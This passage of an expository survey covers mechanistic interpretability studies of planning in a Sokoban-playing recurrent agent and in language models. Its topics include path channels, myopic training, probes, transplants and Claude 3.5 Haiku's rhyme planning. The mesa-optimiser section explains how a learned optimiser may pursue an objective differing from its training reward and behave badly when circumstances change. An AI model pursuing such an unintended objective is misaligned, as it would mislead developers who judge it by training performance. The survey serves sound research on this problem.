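A box-right channel, for example, is active on every square from which the agent will later push a box to the right. The 59 channels in the top three groups are the path channels, and the earlier probes had been combining information from them. The marks can be hard to recognise because some channels store them one or two squares away from the matching position, and some use negative numbers for planned moves.

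To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations. Predictions from the board alone had a correlation of 21%, so these channels aren't just copies of the board.

The network represents near and distant moves in separate channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover about ten to fifty steps ahead. This separation matters when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. While the short-term right channel is active on that square, it suppresses the short-term down channel, but the long-term down channel can hold the later push. Once the agent has pushed the first box,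 the suppression ends and the later push moves into the short-term down channel.

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should impair the agent more than erasing the memory of other channels. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous board, starting with an empty memory. The channels kept whatever the network can compute in one step but lost everything it had built up over earlier steps.

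| Channels reset | Number | Drop in share of medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection shows that the large drop isn't just because there are more path channels than other channels. But the other channels evidently store something useful too, since resetting them reduced the agent's success rate by a tenth.

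### Editing the channels

The researchers also edited the channels directly at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one alternative action, so the results should be compared with the earlier probes' best-case scores, not their much lower averages.

| What was edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread across the board | 99.7% |
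| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

Editing the channels worked only slightly better than editing with a probe for boxes, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement was much clearer for the agent's own movements. The near-perfect scores are less interesting because they come from editing channels just before the output, which is almost the same as changing the action.

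The weights also explain why the box channels matter so much. Agent-movement channels copy the planned pushes from the box-movement channels, shifted one square to where the agent has to stand, and then fill in the walking route between pushes. The next-action channels pick out the planned move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board for the output head to read. This supports Bush and colleagues' impression that the agent plans routes for the boxes and fits its own movements around them.

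### How a route grows

The network builds a route from both ends. The encoder marks pushes leading away from each box it detects and towards each target. The recurrent layers then extend these marks using kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position.

If a box moves right from one square, it arrives on the next square to the right and may continue in the same direction. A forward kernel therefore copies a box-right mark one square to the right. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, because the box may have come from there. Leaving out the gates and the limits on activations, the update for a box-right channel looks roughly like this:

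new *r*(*s*) = *a* × *r*(*s* − 1) + *b* × *r*(*s* + 1) + turns + *e*(*s*)

*r*(*s*) is the mark on square *s*, and *s* − 1 and *s* + 1 are the squares to its left and right. The weights *a* and *b* belong to the forward and backward kernels. The "turns" are marks that turn kernels bring in from channels for other directions, so a route can turn a corner. The last term, *e*(*s*), is information about the board, positive where a route should start and negative where it should stop, such as at a target or an obstacle.

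The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route mostly continues straight until something stops it. As the agent carries out the plan, the new positions of the agent and boxes produce signals that delete the completed moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, meaning a representation of how actions change the environment. The term is reasonable in a limited sense, since the kernels encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. They don't generate a picture of the whole board after each push, which the learned model in I2A was trained to do.

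### An invented example

The following made-up board illustrates the process. The box is at A. The agent can push it right to B, which is a dead end, or down through C to D and then right through E to the target. In this example, the agent can always get behind the box.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A (box) | B | wall |
| Row 2 | C | wall | wall |
| Row 3 | D | E | target |

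The numbers are invented too, and follow simple rules:

- At tick 1, there is a mark of 2 for each direction at A and for pushing right from E. Everything else is 0.
- At each later tick, every mark becomes the sum of the neighbouring marks on its route one tick earlier. The three starting marks also receive another 2.
- All marks stay between −4 and 4.
- When a route reaches the wall, the mark there becomes −4 and stays at that value.
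- If the two marks at A were unequal one tick earlier, the weaker one loses the difference.

| Tick | Right from A | Right from B | At the wall | Down from A | Down from C | Right from D | Right from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
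| 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At tick 2, the route down from the box meets the route back from the target. The blocked route reaches the wall at tick 3, and the negative value cancels the mark at B at tick 4. Until tick 5, the mark at A for pushing right, along the blocked route, is as strong as the mark for pushing down. It then falls to 2 because the mark at B no longer supports it. At tick 6, competition with the stronger mark for pushing down removes what is left.

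The real network runs three layers per tick, so marks can travel more than one square per tick. The example also treats turns like straight moves, although the real turn kernels are weaker.

### Dead ends and competing routes

The negative value at the wall comes from the ConvLSTM layer's *reveal* gate, which in this agent ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 and is strongly negative on some wall squares. When a route runs into a wall, the layer multiplies a positive stored value by this negative gate value, so the output is negative. The extension kernels then copy the negative value back along the route, just as they copied the positive marks forward.

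Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20-by-20 level. The network extended the route from the target straight up, past the correct turning, until it hit a wall, then right until it hit another. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the straight route. The network then took the turning it had missed, and the route from the target joined the one from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall instead of backtracking.

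Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when a mark had lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbouring value to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the short-term rate is lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions and from rules for avoiding deadlocks. The test supports their account of backtracking mainly for more distant moves.

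The short-term channels compete with each other. Each direction's mark on a square strengthens itself and suppresses the marks for other directions there. On a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other over the next two steps. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both routes remained active. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can keep later plans without suppressing them.

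### Strengthening the weights

The explanation also suggested a way to fix some of the failures on large levels. A mark weakens as the kernels copy it across the board. The training boards were small, so the network never had to extend a route very far on them. On a 40-by-40 level, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without any further training. The network could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the missed turning, which it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 was too much for the 40-by-40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop and the network could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

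This is good evidence that fading marks caused the failures, but weaker evidence that the path channels explain everything. Multiplying only the path channels' kernels didn't work as well as multiplying all the kernels that update the hidden state, so other channels must also help maintain a long route.

### Other training runs and missing pieces

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starts and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The automatic labels were imperfect, with an F1 of 73.7% for the original network's path channels, but because the same structure appeared repeatedly, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

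In the original agent, the connections between directions had no pattern of competition for the first 10 million training steps, but the pattern was fully in place by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training.

The explanation is still incomplete. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that these channels contain heuristics for choosing between moves. They are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, because some of the short-term path channels predict the next action almost perfectly. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out the unlabelled channels also affecting actions by another route.

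The clear forward and backward patterns come from averaging many kernels, and most individual kernels don't show the ideal pattern. The researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether the agent searches

Bush and colleagues argued that the agent plans by something like a parallel search from both ends. They had seen decoded routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several parts growing at once. They took the agent's revisions, such as assigning a box to a different target, as signs that it was evaluating its plans. They based these claims on inspecting examples of what the probes decoded.

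Taufeeque and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, with low confidence. They had failed to find a value for each plan. They had also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines one position after another, and found that the agent didn't need more thinking steps on levels where A* had to examine more positions.

The kernels support much of Bush and colleagues' account. Separate weights extend routes forward and backward. Two complete rival routes can be active at the same time, which the 2024 experiments had not found, and removing the suppression between directions stops the network from choosing between the routes. These findings also help explain the other earlier negative results. A probe for the value of a whole plan could easily fail if the network spreads that value over many squares. If the network extends several routes at once, the time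 it needs may depend on how far the marks must travel, not on how many positions A* would examine.

The network handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan and its own values. It chooses between routes through competition on individual squares, and a route's strength depends on the marks around it as they settle. The network has no single representation of the position a plan would lead to, and it doesn't compare finished plans the way a chess engine compares lines of play.

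The network clearly meets two requirements of the 2024 definition of search, because it generates alternatives and selects among them. It is less clear that it evaluates outcomes, as the definition also requires. The negative values indicate that a route leads into a wall, but whether that counts as evaluating an outcome depends on how much of the outcome the network has to represent. "Search" seems a fair word for finding a route for one box, but there is much less evidence that the agent compares complete solutions to a level.

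Taufeeque and colleagues are careful to describe the activations as "analogous to a *value function*", and the published title of their paper mentions planning but not search.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimiser

If the agent does search, it may be a learned optimiser, something researchers had discussed for years without a clear case to study. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for plans, outputs or similar things that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it does its job well, because the person who designed it did the searching.

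Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights that bring in more reward. If the network it produces is an optimiser too, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the training objective, so a network could score well in training while pursuing one its developers didn't intend, and then behave badly when circumstances change. Making the two objectives match is the inner alignment problem.

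Taufeeque and colleagues say that their agent is a mesa-optimiser, citing its planning process and its learned value function, which they identify as the strength of the marks. They also show that this value function differs from the training reward. The reward penalised each step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but the strength of a route's marks doesn't measure its length.

The network normally prefers short routes because they take less time to connect, and the route that connects early suppresses the others. To show this, researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network finished both and chose the longer one, whose marks had become stronger. When the longer route started three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

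It is debatable whether such a signal is an objective. One reason to call it one is that it determines which routes survive, and changing it changes the agent's plan. It could be an objective even though it ignores the step penalty, since the concern about mesa-optimisers is that their objectives can differ from the reward. One could describe the agent as looking for any valid route from a box to a target and stopping when it finds one.

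The experiment with two half-finished routes is also the best argument against the claim. An objective function should give the same plan the same score however the search found it, but here the winner depended on how much of each route was already in place. So the strength of a mark partly measures the progress of the search rather than the quality of the plan. The goal of reaching a target seems to be built into the kernels that start and stop routes at targets. No one has shown that any single part of the network scores a plan by how many boxes it would put on targets.

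The network probably estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels, so the estimate would take path length into account. But the agent doesn't use that estimate to choose its moves.

How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of part of their paper, that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether any particular network is one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, but say they found only "sort of a value function". Their claim is reasonable on a loose reading of the definition, but on a strict one the evidence for the search is considerably better than the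 evidence for the objective.

A simpler network also counts as a learned optimiser under the loose reading. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work at FAR.AI that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that solves mazes with only one path between any two points. The network spreads positive values from the start and the goal and negative values from dead ends, until only the correct path remains positive. The post says this is technically a learned optimiser, but of limited use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue only a very narrow range of goals. The Sokoban agent has a much harder task, but any objective it has is still narrow, since everything Taufeeque and colleagues identified in the kernels concerns moving boxes to targets and getting the agent into position to push them.

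## Whether language models prepare for later words (2023–2025)

Training gave the Sokoban agent a clear reason to prepare, because a careless early push could keep it from earning the reward for finishing the level. A language model is scored in training one token at a time, on how much probability it gave to the token that came next, with no separate reward for preparing a later word in advance.

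Preparation can still pay indirectly. Attention heads let later tokens use what the network computed at earlier ones, and training lowers the sum of the errors, or losses, at all positions:

total loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The computation at the third token affects ℓ₃, the error in predicting the fourth token, and every later error. Training can therefore favour a computation at the third token that doesn't help predict the fourth token but helps predict the tenth. How often this happens in ordinary text is an empirical question.

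### Later words in one token's activations

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming words from the activations at a single token in a single layer of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activations at "in" must lead to "New", the next token, and Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether "York" could be read there too.

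They tried two linear models. One predicts the later word directly, and the other predicts the final-layer activations at the later token, which GPT-J's output stage then converts into a word. They also transplanted the activations into an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and let GPT-J continue from there. In the last version, they replaced the words of that prompt with ten vectors trained to reveal as much as possible about the later words.

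| Method | Accuracy for the token after next (layer 14) |
|---|---|
| Either linear model | about 25% |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | about 20% |
| Transplant into a trained prompt | over 48% |
| Guessing from common word pairs, without activations | 20% |

The linear models did only slightly better than guessing from word pairs. So most of the information about later words is in a form that GPT-J's remaining layers can turn into text but a linear model can't. The trained prompt worked best on middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

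Pal and colleagues measured the 48% accuracy only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. In the transplant tests, GPT-J also received the real tokens in between. To produce "York", it had both the transplanted activations and the word "New", so information about the general topic might have been enough. Familiar names don't explain the result, though, because accuracy on names of several tokens was no higher, at 44%.

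Pal and colleagues showed that activations often contain information about later words. They didn't call this planning, and their experiments didn't establish why training produces it.

### Preparation or by-product

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why information a network computes at one token can help it predict later ones. In "pre-caching", the network computes the information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes whatever best predicts the next token, and the same information happens to be useful for later tokens.

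To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues changed how training assigns credit. Normally, training also uses the errors at later tokens to adjust the computation at the third token. In their "myopic" training, later tokens can still read the third token's activations, but only the loss at the third token, ℓ₃, adjusts that computation. A myopically trained network therefore has no incentive to pre-cache. If it predicts text almost as well as a normal network, breadcrumbs are enough. They call the difference in loss between the two networks the myopia gap.

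They first built a task in which preparation should matter. At each position the network receives a random number *x* and a marker. Usually the right answer is just *x*. At a fraction *p* of positions, the marker instead calls for a sum over the previous ten numbers:

answer = sin(10*x*₁) + sin(10*x*₂) + … + sin(10*x*₁₀)

A small two-layer transformer would have difficulty calculating ten sines at once. It can instead calculate each number's sine when that number arrives and add up the sines later, but the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer.

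| Loss after | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little. In the normal networks, a linear probe could read the sine of each number at that number's own position after the first layer. The probe can't have calculated the sine itself, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have practically no linear relationship. At *p* = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, yet the network still learned to prepare it. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

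Preparing for later tokens mattered much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. Using context therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 with normal training and by 1.93, or about 94% as much, with myopic training, which didn't reward preparation. The myopic network was slightly better than the normal one at the start of a sequence, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but fell behind as the text went on.

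The gap grew with model size in the Pythia models, which Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started with normally trained models and trained them further in the two ways. The trend is therefore harder to interpret, because the gap may partly depend on how well each model adapts to the change. It does fit Hanna and Ameisen's later finding that planning on simple tasks increases with model size. The 64-token sequences are too short to reveal preparation for a later paragraph.

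A small myopia gap doesn't rule out planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. A model that represents "accountant" to choose "an" over "a" is planning backward. But this representation helps predict the next token, so myopic training would also encourage it, and Wu and colleagues would count it as a breadcrumb. The stored sines are the reverse case, because the network prepares them for later use but they don't represent anything it will output. The GPT-2 result is evidence against computation that serves only later tokens, but it leaves open whether the model represents later words when doing so helps it predict the next one.

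### A path that training doesn't teach

During training, a model always receives the correct previous tokens, even when it would have written different ones, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can remove the pressure to plan in exactly the tasks that need planning.

Their test case is a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central start. The model receives the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Here is a small made-up example with start 10 and goal 31:

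10→4, 4→27, 27→31
10→8, 8→15, 15→6
10→22, 22→9, 9→40

The correct path is 10, 4, 27, 31. Only the first step requires a choice, because the arms don't fork. A simple way to choose is to work backwards from 31 to 27 to 4, as the tree solver of Brinkmann and colleagues does.

| Path so far, supplied in training | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | trace the path back from 31 |
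| 10, 4 | 27 | find the edge that starts at 4 |
| 10, 4, 27 | 31 | find the edge that starts at 27 |

The last two predictions need only a lookup, because training has already supplied the right arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the later tokens' losses in the equation above are already low, so they no longer push it to trace the path in advance.

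That leaves the first step, which gives very little guidance. The network has to chain several lookups together, and if any one is wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so training can't reward partial progress. If each lookup had ten candidate operations, a chain of three would have 1,000 possible versions, and a chain of ten would have ten billion.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 and a recurrent model called Mamba on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they found the path only about as often as they would by choosing an arm at random, or a third of the time in the example. When the researchers supplied a random first node, such as 8, most of the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, regardless of the goal, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

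Bachmann and Nagarajan then removed the shortcut by replacing the supplied path with identical placeholder tokens, so that the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. On most graphs, networks trained this way couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some easier graphs they also solved new examples. In the case they tracked, the network learned to predict the later nodes first, as if it had learned the path backwards from the goal. Training the network to write the path in reverse also worked much better, because it can then find each node with a simple lookup.

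The argument is persuasive for graphs of this kind, but it doesn't show that predicting one token at a time prevents planning in general. The tree from Brinkmann and colleagues shown earlier, with its root at 14, is also a star with two arms, and their transformer solved almost every new tree after learning to predict one node at a time. It probably succeeded because its training trees could fork anywhere along the path, whereas in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs every decision is as far from the goal as possible. A fork just above the goal takes only one or two lookups to resolve, so the network could have learned short climbs first and then extended them.

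Later papers took this failure as a starting point. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that training without the supplied path didn't work consistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points out that, in use, the model has to supply the first node itself, and a mistake there spoils everything that follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan also suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with novels in which a conflict comes first, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. A model could learn to deduce the resolution from the text before it and never learn that the writer has to plan the backstory before the conflict.

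### Stacking blocks

In Blocksworld, a planning problem, the player moves coloured blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a goal arrangement. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, trained two language models of about seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the blocks in plans of up to six steps. On the hardest problems, the models completed 61% and 63% of plans correctly. Men and colleagues analysed 400 correct solutions.

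At the first step, a linear probe on Llama's activations predicted the block for the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy was lower for steps further ahead and rose as the model approached the predicted step. Guessing evenly among six colours would score 0.17, but this is a weak baseline because the prompt contains the goal arrangement, so a probe might partly work out the last move from the goal without the model having done so. The test set had only 80 examples, which leaves a margin of about 0.1 either way, and 0.51 is the highest score among the probes tested.

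Men and colleagues then tested whether information from earlier steps affects later ones. They cut off the model's attention to the blocks named in all previous steps, then restored it one step at a time. In Vicuna, restoring attention to the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They took this as causal evidence of look-ahead, because a model that computed only its next move would have stored nothing at step two that could help with step six.

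That inference doesn't hold, because the earlier steps also record which blocks have moved. A model that chose every move without looking ahead would still need this record to compute where the blocks are now, and would perform better when part of it was restored. The experiment shows that the model uses its history, which could be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense. Demonstrating look-ahead would require changing the activations that predict the sixth block without changing the record of past moves.

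### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Studies in 2025 went from single words and moves to much longer stretches of text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) considered the earlier work too narrow. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, they trained small nonlinear probes on eight models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to predict properties of an entire response before the model had written any of it. The probes beat random guessing on every categorical property, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the real values.

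The difficulty is that the answer can often be inferred from the question itself. The right-hand column below lists possible alternatives to a plan, as illustrations rather than findings.

| What the probe predicts | What it might be reading instead |
|---|---|
| length of the response | how broad the question is |
| number of steps in a maths solution | how complicated the problem is |
| which animal will appear in a story | the setting in the first sentence |
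| the option chosen after an explanation | which option fits the question best |
| whether the answer will be correct | how hard the question is |
| whether the model will judge a statement correctly | how well known the fact is |

Dong and colleagues checked that probes trained on one set of questions still worked on another, such as a different collection of maths problems. This rules out quirks of a single dataset as the explanation, but a probe that detects a question's difficulty rather than a plan would also pass. Probes made better predictions on larger models within a family, which could mean that larger models plan more or that they represent the question better.

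Dong and colleagues also applied the probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the plan. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may instead mean that the model represents the same information differently in mid-sentence.

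When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the probes. Activations can therefore hold information about a response that the model can't accurately report.

### Predicting the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (*ParaScopes*, 2025) tried to recover the text of a paragraph from the activations at the line break before it. In one method, which extends Pal and colleagues' transplants, they copied the activations from every layer at the break into a run with no other text and let the model, Llama-3.2-3B, continue writing. In the other, a linear map converted the activations into a summary vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate system called SONAR turned into text.

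They scored each result by its similarity to the original paragraph and compared it with what the model wrote when given the paragraph's first few tokens.

| Information available | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| activations, transplanted | 0.43 |
| first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| activations, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| all of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break thus contained about as much information as five tokens of the paragraph, and it was mostly about the subject. With the linear map, 76% of the results were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% matched the original in moderate detail. Transplanted activations matched it in moderate detail in 15% of cases but missed the subject more often. An attempt to decode an outline of the whole response did worse still, matching even minimal details in only 24% of cases.

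Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about the next paragraph appears in Gemma-2-9B's activations. They had the model write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and transplanted activations from tokens around the break between them. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They consider this moderate evidence that the model plans relatively little beyond the paragraph it is writing.

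The timing also suggests a simpler explanation for the main result. At the break, the model needs the new paragraph's subject to predict its first token. It may encode the subject for that reason, and the information would then help with the rest of the paragraph as a by-product. If the model had planned the second paragraph while writing the first, signs of the plan might have appeared before the break, although Pochinkov and colleagues point out that failing to decode a plan doesn't prove there isn't one.

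### Whether decoding is enough

Hanna and Ameisen argue that none of these results should count as evidence of planning. They say most earlier studies looked for signs of a goal in the activations, whereas planning means reasoning about how to reach a goal. Their story test, described earlier, uses one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, and they consider it evidence that a successful probe doesn't imply planning.

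*ParaScopes* anticipates part of this criticism. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about later text, so that they can test for it without settling how the model works. They accept that a powerful probe might infer a plan that the model doesn't have. The definition is clear and easy to test, but too broad to distinguish a plan from a predictable continuation. By this standard, even the model in Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample, which only counts in twos, would be planning. Dong and colleagues use a similar definition, but leave to future research whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

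Transplants are somewhat stronger evidence than probes. When GPT-J outputs "York" after receiving activations from another text, it has used those activations, so the information in them must be in a form the model can use. But the new prompt contained little else for the model to use. In the original text, GPT-J could also attend to "Madison Square Garden", and might have produced the same words without relying on those particular activations.

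Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to estimate how long a response will take or to catch a likely mistake before the model makes it. These uses require only accurate prediction, whether or not the model is planning. But an edit based on a probe can control what the model writes only if the model uses the information the probe reads. Hanna and Ameisen credit only one of the earlier studies they discuss, a 2025 experiment on rhyming couplets, with causal evidence of planning, because when researchers changed the intended rhyme, the words leading up to it also changed.

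## The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku (March 2025)

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the couplet experiment that Hanna and Ameisen single out. Ameisen worked on both papers. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024.

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the constraint falls on the last word of a line, but the words before it determine whether that word will make sense. A model could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then look for a word that fits, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected the first approach, with separate sets of features for rhyme and meaning that would combine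 only at the last word.

### A readable stand-in for the model

To trace where a word came from, Lindsey and colleagues used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

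*z*ₖ = f(*W*ₖ *h*ₖ)
MLP output at layer *k* ≈ *V*₁ₖ *z*₁ + *V*₂ₖ *z*₂ + … + *V*ₖₖ *z*ₖ

Here *h*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, *z*ₖ is the list of features that read from it, and *W* and *V* are learned matrices. f sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at an average token.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because networks often repeat the same concept layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version omits. If these features do reinforce each other in the real model, the shorter explanation is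 wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a readable but inexact stand-in for the model. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back what the transcoder missed as error terms and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

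The researchers draw this computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a link between two features is

link = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight of a link includes how much the attention heads copied from the source's token to the target's. Adding up the links into a feature gives its total input. In a made-up example, a feature that promotes the word "rabbit" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "rabbit" feature at an earlier token, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for animals, and −0.7 from an error term, which nobody can interpret. The total input is 2.5, most of which comes from the earlier token.

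Real graphs can have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, typically leaving about a tenth of them. The smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group features with related meanings by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the model, which they test by editing the model.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

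Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" backwards through the graph. Much of the route led back to the line break, a separate token that comes before the second line. Features at "it" activated features for words with a similar sound, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These candidate features had positive links to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

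The "rabbit" features seem to be the ordinary ones for that word, not special features for planned words. They might therefore be active because the poem is about grabbing a carrot, without any plan to end a line with "rabbit". The "habit" features are harder to explain this way because habits have nothing to do with carrots. The obvious reason for them to be active at the line break is that "habit" rhymes.

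### Changing the last word

In the first set of edits, the second line was already complete up to "starving", and the model had only to finish it. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to large negative multiples of their usual values, and injected others by activating them strongly. All the edits were at the line break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the endings:

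| Edit at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| none | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| suppress the rhyme with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| replace it with a rhyme in "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

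"Jaguar" and "cobra" don't complete the rhyme, but they make sense after "like a starving". So the features at the line break supply the rhyme, while the words already in the line still push the model towards an animal. The planned word is only one influence on the ending. "Green" makes little sense straight after "like a starving", which may be why the model often inserted a noun first and still ended on "green".

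Lindsey and colleagues then made the "green" edit at one token after another. Only the edit at the line break, which they call the planning site, raised the probability of "green". This result may depend partly on the method. In their editing experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed at their values from the unedited run. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same here, an edit at another token could affect the ending only if attention heads were already copying from that token. The test would then show where the model normally reads its planned word, but not whether it could use one stored elsewhere. Researchers returned to the question of position in 2026, with other models.

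### Changing the words before it

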